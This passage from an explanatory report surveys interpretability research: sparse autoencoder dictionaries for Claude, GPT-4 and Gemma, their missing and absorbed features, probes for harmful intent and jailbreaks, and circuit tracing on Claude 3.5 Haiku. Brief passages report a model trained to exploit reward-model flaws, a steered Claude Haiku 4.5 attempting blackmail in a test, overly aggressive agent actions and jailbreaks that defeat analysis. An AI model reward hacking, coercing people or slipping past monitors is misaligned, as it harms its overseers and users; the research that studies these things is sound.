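| Features left | about 12 million | about 15 million |
| Sparsity rule | L1 penalty, under 300 active per token on average | TopK, a fixed number active per token |
| Reported fidelity | at least 65% of the variance in activations | 98.2% of the loss recovered, or the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |

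The headline size of 34 million was misleading mainly because many of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 1 million and 4 million features, of which only 2% and 35% were dead. Increasing the size about eightfold, from 4 million to 34 million, gave them a little over four times as many working features. OpenAI largely solved the problem by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and adding a training term that used dead features to reconstruct part of the remaining error.

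The fidelity figures measure different things at different depths, so we can't use them to judge which dictionary is better. For Claude, the reconstruction missed up to 35% of the variance at one layer. The two figures for GPT-4 express the same decline in the quality of its predictions, relative to the different baselines explained earlier.

Would a bigger dictionary fix this? OpenAI fitted a formula for reconstruction error to its GPT-4 dictionaries. One term shrinks as the number of features grows. The other depends only on k, the number of features active per token:

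floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k = 128 features active at a time, this floor is about 0.18, so if the fit holds, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 18% of the variance unexplained. This is a long extrapolation. The researchers hadn't expected a floor, and they suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that a sparse sum of directions cannot describe efficiently. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

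In the 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude, 82% of a random sample of features had no activity correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the SAE had found directions that researchers couldn't have found by inspecting neurons one at a time. Random features were also easier to interpret than random neurons. OpenAI was less satisfied with its results on GPT-4, because many randomly chosen activations still didn't fit a single clear meaning. It trained its autoencoder on texts only 64 tokens long, which the researchers thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviours.

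*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers trained it first on activations from the base model, which had seen only ordinary text, and then on chat conversations with the finished model. They used TopK with 64 active features in training but switched to a threshold when they used the features as detectors, since under TopK a feature can turn off merely because other features became stronger.

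### Open dictionaries for Gemma 3

Outsiders can't repeat any of this on Claude or GPT-4. Their best alternative is a set of dictionaries for an open-weight model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a very large set, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind released it in December 2025, with over a trillion trained parameters in total, and said that to its knowledge this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

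Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for every layer of every model it covers, whereas Anthropic's study examined a single layer in depth. Each layer has SAEs at three places: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream afterwards. These have about 16,000 or 256,000 features. Four layers per model also have residual-stream dictionaries with about a million features. No single Gemma dictionary is close to the 12 million working features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but researchers can follow a concept from one layer to the next. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP.

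Several training choices address problems with earlier dictionaries. The training penalises deviations from a target number of active features, and also penalises features that are active too often. The researchers first trained the dictionaries on ordinary text and then adapted them to the chat versions of Gemma, using the models' own answers to real user prompts. Goodfire had already found interesting features with SAEs trained on non-chat text, but those SAEs worked less well in a chat application, probably because many influential features activate on the special markers in chats.

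Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, whether 256,000 or a million, and nothing in Gemma determines what that number should be.

### Concepts without a feature, and features without a fixed meaning

The clearest evidence that dictionaries miss features comes from Anthropic's own study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. For each borough, they gave the model its name, took the five features most active on the last token, and had a person judge whether any of the features' automatic labels referred specifically to that borough.

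Whether a concept gets a feature depends mainly on how common it is. The researchers checked 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of having a feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little rarer than one token in 12 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have the same chance. The researchers thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, even at the one layer they studied.

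A dictionary without a feature for a concept may still represent it by combining other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. So the 60% includes only boroughs with a dedicated feature, and the share the dictionary can represent may be higher.

Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones represent with a single feature, which is called *feature splitting*. A single San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary became two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the largest. Some features in the larger dictionaries were new, such as a group about earthquakes that had no counterpart near the San Francisco feature in the smallest one. The number of features therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose, which makes it hard to say what 100% of Claude's features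 would mean.

*Feature absorption* is a bigger problem for anyone relying on a feature's label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described it in *A is for Absorption*, using features for the first letter of a word. For example, a "starts with S" feature may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already represents that information.

The training loss encourages this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the activation at "short" is their sum. Two separate features, each at strength 1, reconstruct the activation perfectly with a penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing along the sum also reconstructs it perfectly, at strength √2, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Under TopK, it takes up one place instead of two. The loss therefore favours the single feature, which leaves the general "starts with S" feature inactive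 on "short". A monitor built on the general feature would miss cases that the feature's label plainly covers.

Goodfire found something like the reverse in "echo" features, its name for multiple features that activate on similar inputs. The L1 penalty is the same for two copies at strength ½ as for one at strength 1, so it doesn't discourage these duplicates. Turning up one copy was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often meant turning down several. Goodfire also found that among features that looked alike, some steered the model reliably and others did almost nothing. It suspects that some concepts are spread across several layers, so an SAE at one layer captures only part of them.

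### The part the dictionary leaves out

The error term ε has structure, so researchers can't safely ignore it as random noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error vector (the "dark matter" that the SAE fails to explain) and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same texts as smaller ones.

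The errors therefore have structure, so an explanation that uses only the named features may leave out a systematic part of the computation, and adding more features of the same kind may not capture it. Steering experiments tend to hide this because researchers add the error term ε back before the model continues. This helps avoid damaging the model, but it means a successful steering experiment still depends on the unexplained part.

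Two SAEs can also reconstruct the same activations equally well with different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random starting values. Each dictionary had 131,000 features, and only about 30% were shared between runs. Each run may find a different sample from a much larger set of real features, or many of the features may be artefacts of training, and a single dictionary isn't enough to tell which is true. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat runs with different random starts for some settings, so other researchers can at least check whether a feature reappears.

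Some methods avoid one of these problems but introduce another restriction. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits each neuron into several more readable parts that always add up to the original, so there is no error term. The parts still have to come from existing neurons, and the paper tests the method on image models. Its comparison of methods lists the standard SAE as neither stable between runs nor lossless, and one newer SAE variant as stable but lossy.

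### Google DeepMind's negative results and AxBench

An incomplete dictionary might still be useful, so researchers began to compare SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. Anthropic's early comparison had favoured SAEs. For a few concepts, its researchers computed a direction by subtracting the model's activations on one or a few negative examples from its activations on positive examples. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where the SAE feature worked. They stressed that the comparison covered only cases where a researcher has very few examples.

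The result changed with more examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from a Gemma 2 model's activations. They tested the detectors on prompts that differed from the training examples, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

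The baseline, a linear probe on the raw activations, was nearly perfect on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A detector based on one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector combining about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

As a control, the team trained an ordinary linear probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x, instead of on x itself. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Besides spreading harmful intent over too many features, the SAE had therefore lost some of the information that the detector needed. The team decided to give fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority.

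Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *AxBench*, which covers 500 concepts in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of existing SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. They then generated texts with and without each concept and tested two tasks.

The first was detection, scored from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). A simple method, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, scored about 0.94. SAE features chosen by their labels scored about 0.70. When the researchers instead used the labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the SAE score rose to about 0.92. Most of the gap therefore came from unreliable feature labels, and the dictionary often contained a suitable feature.

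The second task was steering, which means making the model express a given concept. A language model judged whether the output expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and the researchers combined the three judgements into a score from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89, the difference of averages 0.24, and SAE features 0.17. Choosing the features with labelled examples did not help here (0.16). These results suggest that a feature can be good for detecting a concept without being good for making the model express it.

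Neither study tested a frontier model, and both used concepts that the researchers had already named and could illustrate with many examples. The case against SAEs is strong for that kind of task.

### Better dictionaries, or a different job for them

Some researchers have replied that the tests used poor dictionaries or poor features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from those that push the output towards it. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with some methods that learn from labelled examples. Tripling the SAEs' AxBench score of 0.17 would still leave them well short of prompting.

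Training methods have also improved. Gemma Scope 2 uses the Matryoshka method, which trains a dictionary's first group of features to reconstruct the activations reasonably well on their own, then does the same for successively larger groups that include the earlier ones. This penalises a general feature in the first group for staying inactive where a more specific later feature applies, because the first group's own reconstruction gets worse. Google DeepMind claims that the method helps SAEs find more useful concepts and fixes some flaws in its previous release. For a few dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2 also adds a training stage that compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE, which pushes the features towards information that later layers use.

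These changes address known defects, and the good results for Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench suggest that the changes help. It is less clear whether they close the gap to a linear probe. A better score also doesn't always mean a better dictionary. Anthropic tried a different sparsity penalty for Claude that improved the standard measures but made the features less interpretable, for reasons the researchers didn't know.

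The more persuasive reply to the negative results is to accept them and use dictionaries for a different purpose. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. A probe requires someone to name the concept first and collect examples of it. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once, and afterwards one or a few prompts are often enough to find features worth investigating, including ones nobody would have thought to look for.

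In an experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its input. Among the features active just before the reply, the researchers noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set its activation to twice its maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't actually forget. The researchers say they might not have predicted this feature, in which case they would have had no reason to build a probe for it.

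Anthropic still uses dictionaries in this way. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes features for security risks and unsafe code that were active when the model took overly aggressive actions. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it was also using them to recognise actions it should avoid. The dictionary helped the researchers find the features, but they had to suppress the features to learn what they did.

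Missing features also limit the use of SAEs for discovery. Othello-GPT, a small research model trained on moves in the board game Othello, is a standard example of why researchers shouldn't choose the concepts in advance. Researchers first looked for features meaning "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", but the model recorded whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. Using an SAE doesn't require researchers to make that assumption, but the SAEs that Aizi (2024) trained on the same kind of model found only 9 of 180 board features. If an SAE finds a feature for deception, researchers have something to test, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

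## How far can circuit tracing explain a single answer?

A feature dictionary shows which features are active at one place in a model, but not how the model gets from a question to its answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following the computation from a prompt to a single output token. Its researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, and found satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those explanations cover only a small part of the model's computation.

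### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Where a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs activations, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, using a small number of active features. In a CLT, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ:

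a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, a_ℓ holds the feature activations, ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output, and the CLT learns the E and D matrices. Training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the explanation, because models often strengthen the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needed Copenhagen features only in the first layer.

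The researchers then build a *replacement model* by swapping every MLP for the CLT's prediction and leaving the attention layers unchanged. Each layer now receives imperfect output from earlier layers, so errors accumulate. To correct for this when studying a single prompt, the researchers run the original model on that prompt and measure how far the CLT's prediction is from the real MLP output at every token and layer. They add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also copy the original attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each token) and the factors that rescale activations between layers, and hold both fixed.

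The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the explanation is good. A CLT that always predicted zero would also produce an exact match, because the error terms would make up the whole difference.

What the corrections buy is simple arithmetic. With attention and rescaling fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each feature, so the direct contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is a product:

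contribution(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from source to target, including those through attention heads. The total input to a feature is the sum of these contributions. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from "Texas" features, 2 from "say a capital" features, 1.5 from error terms and −0.5 from everything else, for a total input of 6. We know how much each source supplied, but we can't trace the 1.5 back any further because error terms have no inputs of their own.

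An *attribution graph* is a diagram of all these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute size of every contribution, scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. They then add up routes of every length:

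B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

B is the sum of A, which covers one-step routes between nodes, A², which covers two-step routes, and so on, so it measures each node's total influence on every other node. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

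Next, the researchers group related features by hand. Three features might respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters if the model is writing an acronym. Grouping is partly a workaround for feature splitting, where one concept is divided among several features. When Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. The simplified diagrams also leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a maths problem. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for.

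Everything so far describes the replacement model, so the last step is to experiment on the original model. The researchers usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal activations and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some of these predictions are almost certain to hold, because the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same weights used to draw the connection. The informative tests measure effects several steps later, especially on the model's answer.

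### From Dallas to Austin

The standard example comes from the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answers "Austin". It could do this in two steps, first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

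In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that push the model to say a capital. Both sets of features then activate features that push it to say "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skip Texas.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

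In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the model's "Texas" features with "California" ones. They found the "California" features by tracing the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, where these features took the position that "Texas" had occupied. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that answer, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also changed the answer, but needed stronger activations.

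This is good evidence that a representation of the state helps produce the answer. It doesn't show how much of the preference for "Austin" came through the two-step route and how much through the shortcut, or whether the model handles other questions of this form the same way. The graph also represents the step from Dallas to Texas as a single connection, so it doesn't show how the model looks up that fact. Other researchers have studied that lookup in more detail.

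### Rhyming and adding

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one token at a time, began choosing a rhyme before it wrote the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and those for "rabbit" also contributed to the word "like", which helped set up the comparison.

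Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. The researchers also activated a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases. In the couplet, the same kind of intervention had no effect at any other token. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the CLT lacks the features that would reveal the planning.

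For 36 + 59, the graph has two main parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum, near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

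When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers had traced a different mechanism, so a model's explanation of its own arithmetic can't replace examining its activations.

The 6-and-9 feature was also active in text that contained no written sum. One example was a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The model had to predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is some of the better evidence that a traced mechanism can be general.

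Addition is unusual because researchers can check a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels this way and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had wrongly concluded from ordinary text examples that the 6-and-9 feature represents any sum ending in 5. They expect such errors to be worse for concepts like refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

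### How much the graphs capture

The two papers evaluate the method partly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and partly on a small 18-layer research model. People sometimes quote the small model's results as if they applied to Haiku.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
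| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Same most likely token after replacing all MLPs | 50% | not stated |
| Share of influence on the output that starts at error terms | 39%, in one example graph | not stated |
| Prompts with a satisfying account | not stated | about a quarter of those tried |

The 50% figure is for the replacement model without error terms, where every mistake can affect later layers. The test was also fairly hard, because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. We can't infer Haiku's rate from this figure, but Haiku's CLT has nearly twice the reconstruction error despite having three times as many features, which gives some reason to expect a lower rate.

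The 39% comes from what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens through features alone. The score was 0.61 in the example, and the rest of the influence began at error terms. The same graph scored 0.80 on the completeness score, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly features. Using separate transcoders for each layer lowered the replacement score on the same prompt to 0.37, but the completeness score only to 0.78.

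The "quarter" is the team's informal estimate of how often they learned something satisfying from a prompt they tried. They chose these prompts themselves rather than sampling them from what users ask. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published cases as a biased selection of successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

In one failed trace, the model had refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal features. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. The gap matters for safety because people who want to get around a model's safeguards often use such unusual inputs.

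Tracing did work on a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tested, whatever the topic. When asked for a poem, the model tended to add a second one about the task. Suppressing features related to the flaws cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

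### Why a head attends where it does

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Sometimes the reason it moved is the whole explanation. After a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The 2025 graph shows only the obvious fact that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". For this kind of prompt, the method explains less than the 2021 analysis of two-layer models, which showed how an attention head finds the right token to copy.

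Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this four months later. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two tokens, one supplying the query and the other the key. If features make up each stream, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (u_i · W u_j) + terms for offsets and errors

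Here f_i and g_j are the activations of features at the query and key tokens, u_i and u_j are their directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. With 200 active features at each token, there would be 40,000 pairs, so the researchers rank the pairs and examine the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

For "Aunt Sally", some heads first moved the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally" to the "Sally" token. The heads that copied the name then responded to names in general and, more strongly, to the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what the copying heads could match, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this result, apparently because later heads compensated for the disabled ones, much as the backup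 heads did in GPT-2 Small.

The method also accounted for a multiple-choice answer that the original graphs couldn't explain. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The relevant attention heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Moving those features from B to another option changed Haiku's answer in line with this explanation.

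To get these results, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each connection to a single attention layer. Otherwise, a connection between distant layers can pass through an enormous number of combinations of attention heads. The drawback is that SAEs don't imitate the MLPs, so contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the exact prompt. The team had also tried multitoken transcoders, which an earlier update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes as replacements for attention layers. These also kept the connections short, but they accumulated so much error that error terms dominated the graphs.

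A score for one token also only partly explains an attention pattern, because how much a head attends to that token depends on the other tokens' scores too. Explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it didn't attend to the others, and the researchers still have to look for those effects by hand. They also didn't study how position matters when a text mentions several aunts.

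In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which queries and keys meet into a few readable components, which produce high attention when the two sides align. HeadVis, also from 2026, is a visual tool for inspecting attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3. According to its page in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a head can look quite different on a broad range of text than on one narrow dataset. A label from a single traced prompt may therefore describe only one of a head's functions.

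### Features that matter by being inactive

Attribution graphs show only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for familiar people and facts suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the standard graph omits them.

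The researchers found this mechanism by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name such as Michael Batkin. They looked at features active in at least one prompt of each pair, so they could still find a feature that was suppressed in the other. The mechanism also helped them explain a hallucination. The model recognised an academic's name, which apparently suppressed its tendency to decline to answer, but it couldn't name one of the academic's papers and made one up.

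Comparisons like this require the researcher to guess which contrast will be informative. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, so including them all is impractical. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, as future work, searching for features that would become active if one other feature were removed.

### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains one token of one answer. The same mechanism can look different on another prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues saw when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing the graphs alone would therefore underestimate how much the three computations share.

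In principle a CLT offers a way around this, because the weights between its features don't depend on the prompt. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues limited the analysis to features active on sums of two numbers below 100 and found that most connections made sense. Elsewhere they found many strong weights between features that never occur together, and which therefore never affect the model's behaviour. They filter these out by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

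adjusted weight(s→t) = w(s→t) × average(a_s a_t) / average(a_t)

If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight between them is zero. The filter therefore hides some of the suppression that the single-prompt graphs also miss. These weights cover only direct routes through the residual stream, not those through attention.

In the May edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) used the adjusted weights to tell apart features that look alike. Two features both seemed to represent green, but only one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass when suppressed. The other connected mainly to features for web colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

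The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature would change the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, on a scale where 0 meant it always put the right feature first and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the output tokens that each feature promotes and its later connections improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small test, and the team asks readers to treat the update like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The result is still a reason for caution about the labels in attribution graphs, because researchers rely heavily on activating texts to write them.

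A different approach is to look for a circuit that covers a whole task from the start. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose CircuitLasso, which uses ordinary statistics in place of interventions. They run the model on many examples, record the feature activations, and use the features at an earlier layer (Z_early) to predict those at a later one (Z_late):

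minimise ‖Z_late − AᵀZ_early‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The second term pushes most entries of A to zero, and the remaining entries are the proposed connections. The method needs one run of the model per example and no interventions. On 16 artificial test cases and the indirect-object task, Yin and colleagues report that it recovered known circuits about as accurately as the leading intervention-based methods, with a fraction of the computation. They also applied it to SAE features and to models with up to 9 billion parameters.

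This more scalable method gives weaker evidence. If one feature drives two others and the analysis leaves it out, the regression may connect the two even though neither affects the other. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a map of the strongest dependencies, not a measurement of causal effects. They also assume roughly linear relationships, which transformers satisfy only approximately. The method's scalability is limited too, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the dictionary size. There are 256 million possible connections between two layers with 16,000 features each, and a trillion between two layers with a million each.

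CircuitLasso finds a circuit for a whole task, while an attribution graph traces a single answer. A task circuit can miss whatever was peculiar to one answer, which is often what someone investigating a strange output wants to know. Other researchers build circuits from raw neurons, so they don't need to train a dictionary.

### Does the replacement work the way the model does?

A CLT learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, but it could compute them differently. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the CLT graph does not show. If the original model does work that way, the CLT gets the right answer but its simpler explanation of the mechanism is wrong.

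Ameisen and colleagues tested how faithfully the local replacement model matches the original by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. In the 18-layer model, the effects one layer after the change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They diverged further with each later layer. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better but did slightly worse on this test, so lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more faithful account of the mechanism.

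Other results were more encouraging. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The experiments on Dallas and on rhyming also mostly came out as the graphs predicted. But those experiments were easy tests to pass, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and checked only whether the results moved in the right direction. A faithful graph should also predict how large an effect changing any single feature at any layer would have, and the method is still far from that.

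Outside work has had similar results. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could recover interesting structure with limited human guidance, but also reports hints that sparse replacement models may break a mechanism down differently from how the original model does.

### The largest model traced so far

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to be the largest model for which anyone has published detailed case studies with full attribution graphs, although Anthropic doesn't disclose its size. The July 2025 attention work used the same model. In 2026, Goel and colleagues steered the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 with a feature related to desperation, which led it to attempt blackmail in a test scenario, but they didn't publish a full graph for it. Public tools cover much smaller models. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, there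 are open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and graphs for Qwen3-4B.

Larger models are likely to be harder to trace, partly because they require more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimate about 3,844 hours. That is little compute for a large company, so compute alone doesn't explain why published graphs stop at Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024. The most detailed public accounts of how a production model reaches its answers still concern that model. Anthropic may have traced larger ones without publishing the results.

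## Are individual neurons and weights more readable than was believed?

The evidence so far suggests that neurons are a good deal more readable than most researchers thought in 2023, though the most quoted comparison, 1.7% of neurons then against 90% now, exaggerates the change. Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they had concluded that a model's own neurons were too tangled to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that this conclusion was a mistake. If it was, researchers could study the neurons directly, with no second network to train and no error term.

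### Where the 1.7% comes from

The low figure comes from a project that Cammarata helped start at OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

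OpenAI announced that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Cammarata's more recent figure of 1.7% is for the same project, "by our most generous measure". He also recalls an Anthropic study of a one-layer model from the year of OpenAI's announcement, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

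A neuron could score low in the OpenAI project because it had no short description or because GPT-4 failed to find one. There was evidence at the time that the 1.7% partly reflected GPT-4's limits as an explainer. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores rose when a more capable model wrote them or when GPT-4 revised its explanation after looking for counterexamples.

### The cat-and-car neuron

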